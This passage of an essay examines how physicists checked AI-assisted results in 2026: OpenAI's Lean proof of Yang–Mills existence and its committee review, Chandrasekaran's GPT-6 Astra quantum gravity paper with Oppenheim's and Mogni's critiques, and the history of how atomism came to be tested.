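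A theory can exist without having a gap. Electromagnetism without matter is an example, because it satisfies the axioms and a photon can have arbitrarily little energy. The two halves of the problem also need different mathematics. Taking the spacing to zero is a question about short distances, where the force is weak, whereas the gap depends on long distances, where it is strong. Solving the formula above for Λ gives

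Λ = (1/a) exp(−8π²/(11g²)),

and the gap should be some fixed multiple of Λ. This function is so flat near g = 0 that all its derivatives there are zero. A calculation that proceeds in powers of g², as most calculations in quantum field theory do, would therefore give a gap of zero at every step.

### The larger claim about a unified theory

OpenAI claimed more than the existence of a theory of gluons. The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, which hosted the review, describes the result in its *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* as one about quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, and about "completions of the Standard Model", with pure Yang–Mills theory as a subproblem. DoNews lists the same steps in its summary of OpenAI's announcement and calls the last, completing the Standard Model, a grand unified theory.

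A good reason to look for a completion of the Standard Model is that its hypercharge force gets stronger at high energies and, in the usual approximation, becomes infinite at about 10⁴¹ GeV. The Standard Model by itself therefore probably has no exact version on an arbitrarily fine grid. A unified theory can avoid this by making hypercharge part of a larger group whose force weakens at high energies. The smallest group that works is SU(5), which Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974. The fifteen left-handed particles of one generation fit into it as a set of five (the down antiquark in its three colours, the neutrino and the electron) and a set of ten.

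A critic quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon said that OpenAI's construction also uses SU(5). The critic called the description of it as "a unified completion of the Standard Model" simply fraudulent, because the construction has no Higgs field. In the Standard Model, the Higgs field gives the electron, the quarks and the W boson their masses. An SU(5) theory needs another such field to separate the strong force from the others. Without it, all 24 force particles remain alike, and only 12 of them match particles that physicists have seen.

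"Fraudulent" seems too strong for what may be a loose use of the word "completion". But a completion should have the Standard Model as a known limit, and if the critic has described the construction correctly, nobody has shown that this one does. Leaving out the Higgs field also makes the problem much easier. The Higgs field interacts with itself in the same way as the single field studied by Aizenman and Duminil-Copin, who proved that its interactions disappear as the grid gets finer.

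A complete SU(5) theory could exist mathematically and still be wrong about nature. The simplest version predicts that protons decay often enough that a detector containing thousands of tonnes of water should have recorded some decays by the mid-1980s, but it recorded none.

In November, OpenAI took a separate approach to the Standard Model itself. In *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, the physicist Nathaniel Craig describes working with GPT-6 Astra on what he calls a candidate definition. The weak force is difficult to put on a grid because it acts only on left-handed particles. In the simplest case, a massless particle with momentum p has energy sin(pa)/a on a grid with spacing a, instead of the usual p. This energy is zero at p = 0, as it should be, but also at p = π/a, where the slope is reversed. The second zero behaves like an unwanted extra particle of the opposite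 handedness.

### Comparing the theorem with the claim

OpenAI first sent its material to Gross, who had won a Nobel Prize for the 1973 discovery. He recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe had worked on existence proofs since the 1960s and helped write the official problem. Douglas had followed progress on it for two decades. The blogger 4gravitons, who had followed this research only occasionally and from the outside, had not expected AI to settle the problem soon (*Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026). The blogger thought AI could solve hard problems but that experts might not agree on which approach counts as a solution.

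Checking the formal statement was much harder than it was for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement had been in Mathlib for more than a year. Lean's users had no agreed definition of a quantum field theory, a gap noted in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on AI and mathematics. OpenAI therefore had to supply definitions along with the proof, and a mistake in either could have made the theorem worthless.

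On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions and problem statement in Lean with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the informal one. The informal proof is 1,147 pages long, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026).

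In their fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was initially "a bit too weak" because it didn't establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

The statement gives no details of the weakness, but such a theorem can fall short by asserting only that some theory satisfies the axioms. A theory of particles that never interact would be enough to prove that. If the theorem specified an interacting theory, any interacting theory would still do. The theorem must also connect the abstract theory with the equations of Yang and Mills. Jaffe and Witten ask for measurable quantities that correspond to particular combinations of the Yang–Mills field, and they require these quantities to behave at short distances as the 1973 discovery predicts.

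Fluctuations in the energy density at two points a distance r apart are correlated, and at short distances the correlation is close to a constant divided by r⁸. The constant is proportional to the number of gluons, which is eight for SU(3) and three for SU(2), so checking it would expose a theory built with the wrong group. The difference from this formula should shrink in proportion to 1/ln(1/(rΛ)), because g² does. A theory without interactions would have no such difference. Writing a condition like this requires knowing what physicists expect of the theory, which a person can't learn just by following the 1,147 pages.

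Douglas and colleagues also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction builds on. Proof checkers do not test for this, since a theorem is equally valid whoever had the idea. Credit still matters for the review because people who know the earlier work are best placed to explain the new proof and to notice if it applies a result where that result does not hold.

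By 25 November the committee had assessed only a small part of what OpenAI had announced:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Pure Yang–Mills theory exists | Assessed, and passed the committee's stronger tests |
| Quantum chromodynamics exists | Not yet assessed |
| A unified completion of the Standard Model exists | Not yet assessed |
| Yang–Mills theory has a mass gap | Not claimed |

### The dispute over releasing the proof

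For the first two weeks, only the committee could read the proof. In its first statement, the committee had argued that it should check such an important claim carefully before distributing it. Many mathematicians objected. OpenAI had earlier prompted the creation of AGMAI, an advisory group of nine mathematicians, although Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, insists that the group is independent and unpaid. AGMAI pointed out that OpenAI had promised to release the proof when the Lean version was complete, which it now was. In the words theHigherGeometer quoted on 27 October, there was "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further".

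The committee announced on 9 November that it would put the Lean proof online. The next day, Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that part of the material was still missing. On 25 November the committee released everything else it had, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it knew of. Douglas and colleagues still thought a short, fixed delay was a good idea, and compared it to the few days that arXiv, the server where physicists post their papers, holds submissions for moderation. But they conceded that a group should not set the rules it applies to others, and they wanted a professional society to organise a discussion.

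The weak theorem is a good reason to check a claim before anyone relies on it, but a weaker one for checking in private. Other experts could have found the same problem if they had had the files, and dozens of people checked the Riemann proof on the day it came out. Still, a Yang–Mills proof that compiled without errors would have convinced many people immediately, and for a while they would have believed something the theorem didn't establish.

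### What the proof adds to the evidence

Physicists did not need the proof to believe in Yang–Mills theory. Experiments at Brookhaven, Stanford, CERN and elsewhere had confirmed its predictions, as the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Yang-Mills Theory* notes. For example, the measured strength of the strong force, g²/4π, falls from about 0.33 at 1.8 GeV to 0.12 at 91 GeV, in agreement with calculation. The theory also accounts for the mass of ordinary matter, which comes almost entirely from the energy of quarks and gluons, as Antipov (2026) explains in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*. The masses of the three quarks in a proton add up to about 1% of the proton's mass. Simulations on Wilson's grid give the whole mass to within a few percent.

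The proof shows that there is an exact theory for the approximations to approximate, but it adds no measurement to this record. Strictly speaking, it doesn't concern the theory that the experiments tested, because the assessed part covers only gluons and every real proton also contains quarks.

A proof of existence would be more informative for an untested theory than for Yang–Mills theory, because the answer would be in real doubt. Few physicists expected Yang–Mills theory not to exist, but nobody knows whether most proposals for quantum gravity can be made exact. A proposal that was proved exact would have survived a severe check. But the proof would also leave more undecided, because there would be no measurements to supplement it. SU(2), SU(3) and SU(4) all have Yang–Mills theories, and physicists know from experiment that the strong force uses SU(3). If an AI constructed three exact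 theories of quantum gravity, each with a formal proof, the proofs would not help anyone choose among them.

A theory can also describe nature well without existing as an exact theory at all energies. The Standard Model probably doesn't exist in that sense, yet it is the most accurately tested theory in physics. But a proof of non-existence would rule out a theory's claim to be fundamental, since a theory that breaks down at some energy needs a deeper one to replace it there.

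### Speculation, proof and understanding

Long before the review, Jaffe had considered how proof relates to evidence in *"Theoretical Mathematics"*, a 1993 essay he wrote with the mathematician Frank Quinn. Ideas from string theory and quantum field theory were then producing mathematical conjectures, often without proofs. Jaffe and Quinn compared this speculative work to theoretical physics and argued that proof does for mathematics what experiment does for natural science. The nLab, an online encyclopedia for mathematicians and physicists, quotes them as calling the two roles "functionally analogous".

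They accepted speculation as long as authors labeled it, writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" for a result without a proof, and "predict" instead of "show". They also wanted most of the credit to go to whoever supplies the proof. Otherwise, they warned, a famous mathematician can announce a result with an incomplete argument, and then nobody gets rewarded for filling in the details and nobody can safely build on the result. One of their examples was William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces.

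Their rule about labels fits the October announcement well. "Yang–Mills theory exists" is a theorem, while "this is a completion of the Standard Model" is at best a conjecture. Their analogy fails for a theory of nature, because no proof can show that the theory's axioms describe the world.

Thurston replied in 1994 with *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought Jaffe and Quinn should have asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. As a young man he had quickly proved a series of major results on foliations, which divide a space into layers. The proofs were sound, but within a few years most people had left the subject, partly because they expected him to solve everything in it. When he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he therefore put more effort into giving others ideas and tools they could use, and a community grew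 around them.

Thurston also discussed the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that worked through well over a thousand cases. He thought few of the mathematicians who were unhappy with the proof doubted the result. They wanted to understand why it was true, and the computer's output did not help them.

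*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes the opposite attraction, that a proof which passes Lean's kernel is certain to establish its statement "without any need to read the proof itself". Both views can be right, since one is about certainty and the other is about what mathematicians want from their work. The mathematicians who objected to AI companies' releases in 2026 mostly took Thurston's side. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 survey replies, starts from the norm that authors should understand their own arguments and notes that someone who prompts an AI may now be unable to. The Association for Human Mathematics went further in its October statement on OpenAI's 722 papers, denying that the release advanced mathematics at all (AHM, 2026). That is hard to defend if any of the theorems are useful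 to someone, but Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that a flood of correct proofs can do a field some harm.

### Accepting what nobody can follow

Well before AI, mathematicians accepted results that no single person had followed in full. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up more than ten thousand pages by about a hundred authors. They announced its completion in the early 1980s, and others used it freely. But one part was missing, and filling the gap took until 2004 and about 1,200 more pages. People trusted the classification because each part had some expert who understood it. This worked tolerably well, but an AI's proof may have parts that no expert has understood.

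Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, expects the problem to get worse. Chua (2026), in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, reports a talk in which he suggested that humans may be incapable of understanding a theory of everything, just as cats will never understand chess. His evidence was that AI models grow roughly tenfold each year while people stay as they are. This shows that machines may come to understand more than people do, but not that people couldn't learn a final theory from a patient machine. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, who spoke next, answered that asking good questions remains a human strength. That doesn't address whether people could understand such a theory, and both men expected AI to learn to ask good questions within about ten years.

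If Schwartz is right, physicists could still use a testable theory they didn't understand, as long as a machine derived predictions from it and the predictions kept coming true. Many people rely on weather forecasts this way. Without experimental tests, physicists would have to rely on checks like those in the Yang–Mills review, which require people to understand the theorem even if they can't follow its proof. The committee could write stronger tests because its members knew what a gluon field should do. If nobody can grasp a theory's basic concepts, nobody can tell whether its formal definitions express them, and Lean would certify a statement whose meaning is unknown.

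People could still check the parts that overlap with familiar physics. For example, a machine could prove that the theory reduces to general relativity when gravity is weak, and a physicist could read that statement because it concerns only a limit that physicists already understand. But the proof would not help anyone judge the new theory's claims about the Planck scale.

The physicist David Deutsch is more optimistic than Schwartz about what people can understand. He argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans can understand anything that anyone can explain, given enough time and memory, and that computers can help with both. He also proposed that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons well because it also requires them to be opposite in the two hemispheres, and nobody can adjust the explanation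 to avoid this. By this standard, the match between the two conditions that Green and Schwarz found in string theory is impressive, and the constant γ in loop quantum gravity is less so. However, being hard to vary doesn't make an explanation true, and Deutsch also wants theories to be tested by experiment.

SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* recounts an exchange from September 2025 between Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and David Deutsch. Altman asked whether a future model that worked out quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so would count as a general intelligence, and Deutsch said he thought it would. Commentators sometimes credit Deutsch with the demand that a machine explain its reasoning before anyone accepts its theory, but Altman proposed the condition, and it concerned the model's intelligence, not the theory's truth.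 An explanation would help people look for mistakes and think of experiments. But Altman's question presupposes that someone could tell that the model had worked out quantum gravity, and a fluent explanation of a wrong theory might sound just as good.

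## How physicists examined a quantum gravity paper written with GPT-6 Astra

On 25 November 2026, the day the Yang–Mills committee released the last of OpenAI's files, a paper proposing a quantum theory of gravity appeared online. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford, had written it with GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared it, and it spread quickly. The paper had no formal proof to check in Lean, and no experiment could test most of what it describes, so physicists had to judge it by reading and calculating. Within a week, two of them had published detailed objections.

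### What the physicist and the model each did

In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, Chandrasekaran (2026) claims to have a quantum version of general relativity for empty four-dimensional spacetime, with no fixed background. He reports that its calculations stay finite however short the wavelengths included, and that a region of limited size has only finitely many independent quantum states. He also reports that the theory reproduces the standard black hole entropy, along with the logarithmic correction that Sen had calculated, and that at low energies it reproduces Einstein's equations with their first quantum correction.

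He is the only author. In the acknowledgements he writes that he developed "several of the calculations and proofs" in back-and-forth collaboration with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so that is far more text than anyone could read, though much of it was probably the same material fed to the model repeatedly. OpenAI provided the computing, and he thanks "my OpenAI colleagues" for their encouragement. He does not say which calculations the model worked on, or whether any of the main ideas came from it. The model is strong at mathematics. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level problems. But Chandrasekaran had been publishing on light cones and horizons in general relativity since 2018, and the framework builds on that work.

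He also thanks more than a dozen physicists, including Andrew Strominger and Juan Maldacena, for discussions and comments on the draft, though this does not imply that they endorse the paper.

### Solving the constraints on light cones

Some of Einstein's equations determine how a geometry changes with time. The others, called constraints, restrict which geometries can exist. A theorist can quantise everything and then impose the constraints on the quantum states, which leads directly to the problem of time. Chandrasekaran instead solves the constraints classically first, then quantises only what is left.

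This is hard on an ordinary slice through spacetime, but on a light cone the constraints become ordinary differential equations along the light rays. He therefore works in a causal diamond. For an event p and a later event q, the diamond contains every event that a signal from p can reach and from which a signal can reach q. Its boundary consists of two light cones, one opening from p and one closing on q, which meet in a surface called the corner. If q happens two seconds after p at the same place in flat spacetime, the corner is a sphere with a radius of one light-second.

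Now follow a thin bundle of light rays along the first cone. Let u measure the distance along the rays and let r be the square root of the bundle's cross-section, scaled so that r = u in flat spacetime. A gravitational wave that crosses the cone stretches the bundle in one direction and squeezes it in another. Physicists call the rate of this distortion the shear, σ, and one of the constraints is

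d²r/du² = −½σ²r.

Since σ² is never negative, waves always focus the light. The shear along every ray and some data at the corner, such as its area, determine the rest of the cone's geometry, which can be found by integration. The free variables are therefore the corner data and the gravitational waves that cross the cone. Chandrasekaran quantises the waves in the usual way, using states defined by the number of gravitons in each wave pattern. Oppenheim thinks the classical part of this is sound.

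Focusing is also meant to cure the infinities. Waves of very short wavelength produce a lot of shear, and the resulting focusing suppresses their contribution. A calculation that expands in powers of Newton's constant from the start would miss this. The integral

∫₀^∞ dx / [(1 + x)²(1 + gx)]

shows how that can happen. For g = 0.01 it is about 0.963. Someone who expands it in powers of g gets 1, then g times an infinite integral, and then worse. The idea that gravity might tame infinities is old. Richard Arnowitt, Stanley Deser and Charles Misner showed in 1960 that it makes the energy of a classical point charge finite, and Chandrasekaran cites them.

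He has not yet calculated what happens when two gravitons collide. In a revised version of the paper, he calls this an important test and leaves it for later. The calculation would be a good test because general relativity already gives the answer at low energies.

### A clock that measures size

How many quantum states fit into a region depends on how big the region is, and in quantum gravity its size fluctuates. Coordinates cannot define the size, so Chandrasekaran uses the light rays instead. His "gravitational clock" measures how far light has to travel along the cone before the bundle is as wide as it is at the corner. For a round corner of radius b, the reading along one ray is

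u = b ∫ e^Ξ(v) dv.

Here v is r/b, which runs from a small starting value ε up to 1. Ξ(v) is the accumulated focusing, a weighted sum of the squared shear along the ray up to v. Without waves, Ξ is zero and the clock reads (1 − ε)b. If a burst of waves near the start raises Ξ to 0.69, the reading roughly doubles. The full clock averages over all the rays.

Next he keeps only states in which the reading is at most some length ℓ. Because Ξ cannot be negative, b is then at most ℓ/(1 − ε), which limits the corner's area. This restriction also excludes strong waves, because they increase the reading.

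He first works through a toy theory, with one dimension of space and one of time, in which the cap is not enough. The theory has no shear, and matter can be in any state without affecting the clock, so infinitely many states stay within the cap. He argues that only finitely many do in four dimensions.

### From finitely many states to an entropy

The argument for a finite number is by contradiction. Suppose infinitely many independent states pass. Their corner areas all lie between zero and the ceiling, so if we divide that range into a finite number of narrow bands, at least one band must contain infinitely many of the states.

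Chandrasekaran then boosts one side of the corner, setting the observers there in motion relative to those on the other side. The boost multiplies each state by a phase that depends only on the corner's area, so it affects all states in a narrow band of areas almost identically. In a smooth spacetime, however, correlations between gravitons on opposite sides of the corner depend on the boost. He constructs a quantity that is positive in the smooth spacetime but zero or negative in partial sums over the supposedly infinite set of states, and concludes that there cannot be infinitely many.

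He relies on a principle called gluing to compare the two. Under this principle, one can cut a spacetime along a surface, sum over all the states on that surface, and recover the result for the uncut spacetime. The argument works if gluing holds and the sums converge.

Because the number of states is finite, Chandrasekaran can define a trace, a sum with one term for each state, and derive the entropy of a horizon from it. He then calculates the logarithmic correction to the entropy from the first quantum correction to general relativity and gets Sen's coefficient. This is encouraging, since loop quantum gravity did not reproduce that coefficient. But the coefficient also follows from general relativity at large distances, so the agreement mostly tests the low-energy part of the theory. Chandrasekaran also infers the distribution of possible areas from the correction, whereas a count of states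 would start with the possible areas and derive the entropy.

### Oppenheim's three questions

Oppenheim published his assessment on 26 November, a day after the paper came out. He called its author a serious physicist but wrote that the paper "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity". He had been suspicious from the start because the paper belongs to the canonical quantisation programme, whose original version stalled in the 1980s. That history is a reason to read the paper carefully, but it doesn't show that the paper contains a mistake. Oppenheim also has a competing theory, in which gravity remains classical. His specific objections are much stronger than his general suspicion, and he organised them around three questions that he thinks anyone should ask about a new theory of quantum gravity.

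According to Oppenheim, the paper derives the black hole entropy by analytic continuation rather than by counting states. In this older kind of argument, a real quantity such as a boost takes imaginary values, and the calculation can give the right entropy without identifying the states. He added that the result depends on the claim that a region has finitely many states, and that the proof of this claim is circular because it assumes the finite trace it sets out to show.

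Oppenheim found that the paper imposes diffeomorphism invariance as an axiom, without showing that the axioms are consistent or that any theory satisfies them. Chandrasekaran partly answers this in the revised paper by comparing two ways of slicing the same region into successive moments. The energies that drive the evolution in the two slicings differ only by a function of time. This difference changes only an overall phase, which the phases at the boundary cancel.

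He concedes that many different quantum theories would pass this check. Suppose that the energy contains the classical term q⁴p², where q is a position and p a momentum. In quantum theory the order matters:

½(q⁴p² + p²q⁴) = q²p²q² − 4ħ²q².

The average on the left and the product q²p²q² are both reasonable quantum versions of the same term, but they differ by an amount that depends on q, so they lead to different physics. The phases would cancel with either version. Oppenheim also doubts that solving the constraints before quantising gives the same theory as imposing them afterwards. Chandrasekaran shows that the two approaches agree for one simple constraint, which requires the areas on the two sides of a corner to match, but he leaves the question open for the constraints in the interior.

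Chandrasekaran claims that the theory reduces to general relativity, but Oppenheim objects that the argument relies on an energy operator that Chandrasekaran never constructs. This would hardly matter in a theory with finitely many variables, because the standard rules for turning classical quantities into operators guarantee that the quantum equations of motion approach the classical ones as ħ goes to zero. But gravity has infinitely many variables, and an operator that is well defined for any finite number of them may not exist for all of them together. In one revision, Chandrasekaran writes that he expects the evolution to converge as he includes ever shorter wavelengths, and he states what someone would have to prove. Oppenheim's objection therefore holds, but it concerns a gap in the argument, and he has not shown that the theory has the wrong classical limit.

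He describes these as quick checks that anyone can make. The questions are quick to ask, but answering the first meant finding an assumption buried in a long technical proof, which most people who shared the paper could not have done.

### Twenty-one known obstacles

To be more certain, Oppenheim asked a group of AI agents running Anthropic's Claude to act as referees. They first listed the known obstacles to canonical quantisation from the literature, and then checked whether the paper made progress on each. They found 21:

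| Treatment in the paper | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| Solved | 1 |
| Sidestepped | 7 |
| Assumed away | 6 |
| Not mentioned | 7 |

The one solved obstacle was minor, and the solution was a standard trick. Oppenheim published the agents' work so that others could check it. He knows the subject well enough to be confident that the paper does not establish its claims, but he did not check every detail of the agents' work.

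The list of obstacles is more informative than the numbers. Sidestepping an obstacle can be legitimate. For example, solving the constraints classically avoids having to decide how to impose them on quantum states, which is the method's main attraction. The six obstacles that the paper assumes away are more damaging, because anyone who claims to have quantised gravity is claiming to have dealt with them. Oppenheim acknowledges the irony that Claude comes from OpenAI's main competitor. AI referees may also make the same mistakes as one another.

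Making such a list took an expert and some computing time, but it can be reused for the next paper of this type. Oppenheim would like researchers in every approach to quantum gravity to publish the obstacles their approach faces, as he has done for his postquantum theory. *How to train your slop cannon*, a guide he wrote with Tobias Osborne and Danielle Loader, describes some of their methods for telling real results from AI-generated papers that only look like results. He expects many more such papers and thinks the next one may be harder to detect.

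### Why the clock may have no low readings

Christopher Mogni analyzed the mathematics in more detail. His *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* (2026), published by 1 December, responds to the first version of the paper and examines two steps in its argument. The first concerns whether any states satisfy the cap.

The difficulty comes from the squared shear in Ξ. If two quantities X and Y satisfy XY − YX = iλ, quantum theory requires

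⟨X²⟩ + ⟨Y²⟩ ≥ |λ|

in every state, where the angle brackets mean an average over many measurements. The two quantities can therefore never both be exactly zero. Suitable patterns of shear along a light ray form pairs of this kind. Each pair adds a minimum amount to Ξ even when there are no gravitons at all, and a finer resolution along the ray brings in more pairs.

Mogni worked this out in the linearized theory, in which the waves are too weak to affect one another. With N patterns, the minimum of Ξ grows at least as fast as N². If this lower bound is 1 at some resolution, it is 4 at twice that resolution and 16 at four times. Since the clock contains e^Ξ, the corresponding factors in its reading are about 2.7, 55 and 9 million. For any cap on the reading, there is a resolution beyond which no state has a reading below the cap, so there are no permitted states to count.

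Chandrasekaran had estimated that nearly all of a typical starting state passes if the cap is high enough. Mogni points out that this estimate was for a fixed resolution. The order in which the cap is raised and the resolution refined matters, as the order of limits did for the flatness of spinfoams. In the linearized theory, raising the cap at a fixed resolution recovers nearly all of the state, but refining the resolution first leaves nothing to recover.

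The full theory could behave differently, because strong waves do affect one another. Mogni checked the leading classical effect of this interaction and found that it leaves the troublesome short-distance term unchanged, as long as the area at each point of the corner is held fixed. He could not work out the quantum effects, so he derived a test instead. In any state with finite focusing, the average of XY − YX must shrink to zero as patterns are squeezed into ever shorter stretches of the ray. He conjectures that no state in the full theory passes this test.

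A physicist's first reaction to this kind of infinity is to subtract it, as people routinely do with the energy of empty space. But then Ξ can be negative, and the cap no longer limits the corner's area. Mogni also found that a subtracted clock may admit too many states. In the simplest approximation, a wave very near the corner delays the light only over the short stretch that remains, so it adds almost nothing to the reading. Two operations A and B that add such waves satisfy

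AB = e^(iθ)BA.

In a space of d dimensions, taking the determinant of both sides gives e^(iθd) = 1. One can choose a wave strength that makes this false for every whole number d. So if the subtracted clock has a lowest reading and responds to added waves in the standard way, there are infinitely many states below any cap above that reading. Mogni says this proof does not carry over to the exact clock, in which the same waves cause enormous delays.

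### A sum that has to be finite

The second step is the gluing argument, and here Mogni grants that some states do pass and that the area has a ceiling. Let d be the number of these states, and let T be the total that gluing gives when one simply adds up all their contributions. Because the area is limited, no state contributes less than some fixed positive amount c, and none contributes more than 1. So

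cd ≤ T ≤ d.

For example, if c is 0.01 and T is 1,000, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 states. If T is finite, d is also finite.

This makes the boosts and the narrow bands unnecessary when T is already known to be finite, and they cannot be used otherwise. The contradiction between partial sums that are never positive and an uncut result that is positive arises only if the partial sums converge to that result. Oppenheim had made much the same objection in half a sentence, and Mogni turned it into a short proof.

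He also gives an example in which the rest of the argument holds but the conclusion is false. In it, the clock responds only to coarse patterns of waves across the sky. Finer patterns can then be added without changing the area, the clock's readings or the response to a boost, so infinitely many states share all three. The area still has a ceiling, and one can still divide it into bands. The real clock does respond to fine patterns, so the example is not direct evidence about the real number of states. It only rules out a proof that relies on the ceiling and the boosts alone. Dividing each contribution by the total to get probabilities does not solve the problem either, because with infinitely many states of comparable weight, the probability of each one goes to zero.

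Mogni suggests filling the gap by extending an approximate calculation from an appendix to the paper. The calculation points to a finite T, but it covers only a well-behaved class of geometries. Extending it to all the states that the clock permits would give the proof the independent input it needs.

He shows that Chandrasekaran has not established that the permitted states exist or that there are finitely many of them, so the results that depend on this, such as a discrete list of possible areas, are not established either. He does not show that the theory is false. His strongest result, that the space of states is empty, applies only to the linearized version.

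### What the revisions changed

Chandrasekaran posted a revised version on 1 December and another a few days later. He does not cite Mogni where he discusses the clock, so it is unclear how far the changes are a reply, but several concern steps that Mogni discussed. He gives a longer argument that some states pass under the cap, and calls the result "strong evidence". A key estimate in that argument still treats the focusing as finite at a fixed resolution, which Mogni had objected to. He writes in the closing discussion that a full proof for the quantum clock "remains to be done". In one of the two revisions, he also lists the short-distance behaviour of the shear among the things that a mathematical treatment would have to justify.

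He still claims that the number of states is finite. He argues on physical grounds that uncut spacetime is smooth at the corner and gives a finite answer, and that the choice of where to cut should make no difference. Many good results in theoretical physics started from reasoning of this sort, including some that mathematicians later proved. But it makes the result conditional, much like the theorem that Douglas formalized. If a theory exists in which gluing holds and the total is finite, then a region has finitely many states. That follows in one line from Mogni's inequality. The paper does not show that such a theory exists, which is the difficult part.

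The paper still has merits. The classical analysis seems to be right, and the comparison with two-dimensional gravity shows clearly why shear matters. Chandrasekaran also wrote down an explicit clock, which made the proposal easier to criticise because Mogni could calculate the clock's lowest reading.

### A verdict in ten days

Physicists took about ten days to find that the paper does not establish a quantum theory of gravity. Oppenheim identified the main gaps in one day, with help from Claude. Within the week, Mogni proved that one of these gaps was real and that another was at least a serious danger. By early December, the author had described part of the proof as unfinished. All of this happened before any journal had published the paper. Hsu's paper with GPT-5, by contrast, had been through peer review before Oppenheim found its flaw.

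Physicists didn't need an experiment because the dispute was about what follows from the paper's assumptions. But it involved only two critics and one author, and none of them has settled whether the theory itself can be made to work. The next step, under Mogni's test, is to find a state with finite focusing in the full theory or prove that none exists.

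## Theories that waited decades for a test

Chandrasekaran's critics needed only about a week because they were checking an argument. Testing a theory against nature can take much longer. Atoms, gravitational waves and the Higgs boson all took decades to be confirmed, and the physicists who believed in them early were right. Ruiz de Olano, Dawid and McCoy observe in *Non-Empirical Physics from a Historical Perspective* that both sides in the dispute over string theory appeal to history. Its defenders emphasise how unification and elegance have driven progress, while its critics emphasise how experiments have kept physicists from going astray. Which side the history supports depends a good deal on which theories one looks at.

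### Atoms

In 1808 John Dalton proposed that each chemical element consists of identical atoms with a characteristic weight. This explained why elements combine in fixed proportions and predicted that when two elements form several compounds, the proportions are in simple ratios. For example, a given weight of carbon combines with twice as much oxygen in carbon dioxide as in carbon monoxide. Chemists soon confirmed the prediction, but no instrument could show an atom. Jöns Jacob Berzelius objected that everything testable in Dalton's theory already followed from the laws of proportion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century*. For decades, chemists could read a formula like H₂O as a statement about weights without deciding whether atoms exist.

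The evidence improved with the kinetic theory of gases, which James Clerk Maxwell developed from 1859. The theory treats a gas as many colliding molecules. It predicted that the viscosity of a gas doesn't depend on its density, because halving the density halves the number of molecules carrying momentum but doubles the distance each travels between collisions. Hardly anyone expected this, but experiments confirmed it.

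Another prediction of the kinetic theory of gases failed. The ratio of a gas's two specific heats (at constant pressure and at constant volume) should be 1 + 2/f, where f is the number of independent ways a molecule can hold energy. A molecule of two atoms can move in three directions and rotate about two axes, so f is 5 and the ratio is 1.40, as measured for air. But Maxwell pointed out that molecules must also vibrate, because they emit light of definite colours. Vibration raises f to at least 7, which lowers the ratio to 1.29 or less. Nobody could explain the discrepancy until quantum mechanics, so a theory that was basically right faced a serious objection for half a century.

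Meanwhile, thermodynamics could predict which way a chemical reaction would go without assuming anything about what matter is made of. Wilhelm Ostwald and Pierre Duhem thought science should work the same way. *A Changing Dichotomy* (2019) recounts that when people spoke of atoms, Ernst Mach replied, "Have you seen one?"

Jean Perrin settled the matter for most scientists with experiments that he began in 1908. He suspended resin grains about 0.4 micrometres across in water and counted them at different heights under a microscope. If molecules constantly knock the grains about, the grains should thin out with height in the same way as a gas does:

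n(h) = n(0) e^(−mgh/k_BT),

where n is the number of grains per unit volume, m is a grain's mass minus that of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity and T is the temperature. In one series, the number halved every 30 micrometres or so. Oxygen at the same temperature would halve in density every 5.4 km, about 180 million times as far. An oxygen molecule must therefore weigh about 180 million times less than a grain does in water. Perrin knew the size and density of the grains, so he had in effect weighed a molecule.

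Perrin's result for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen, was 6.8 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.0 × 10²³. The experiment could easily have gone differently. The same formula would have given an infinite number if the grains had all sunk to the bottom, and zero if they had spread out evenly. He then listed thirteen ways to determine the number, from phenomena as different as radioactivity and the viscosity of gases, and the results roughly agreed.

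Ostwald gave in, writing in 1908 that even a cautious scientist could now speak of "experimental proof" of atoms. *Brownian Motion, "Diverse and Undulating"* (2007) calls this concession magnanimous. Mach and Duhem never accepted atoms, according to *Viscosity from Newton to Modern Non-equilibrium Statistical Mechanics*.

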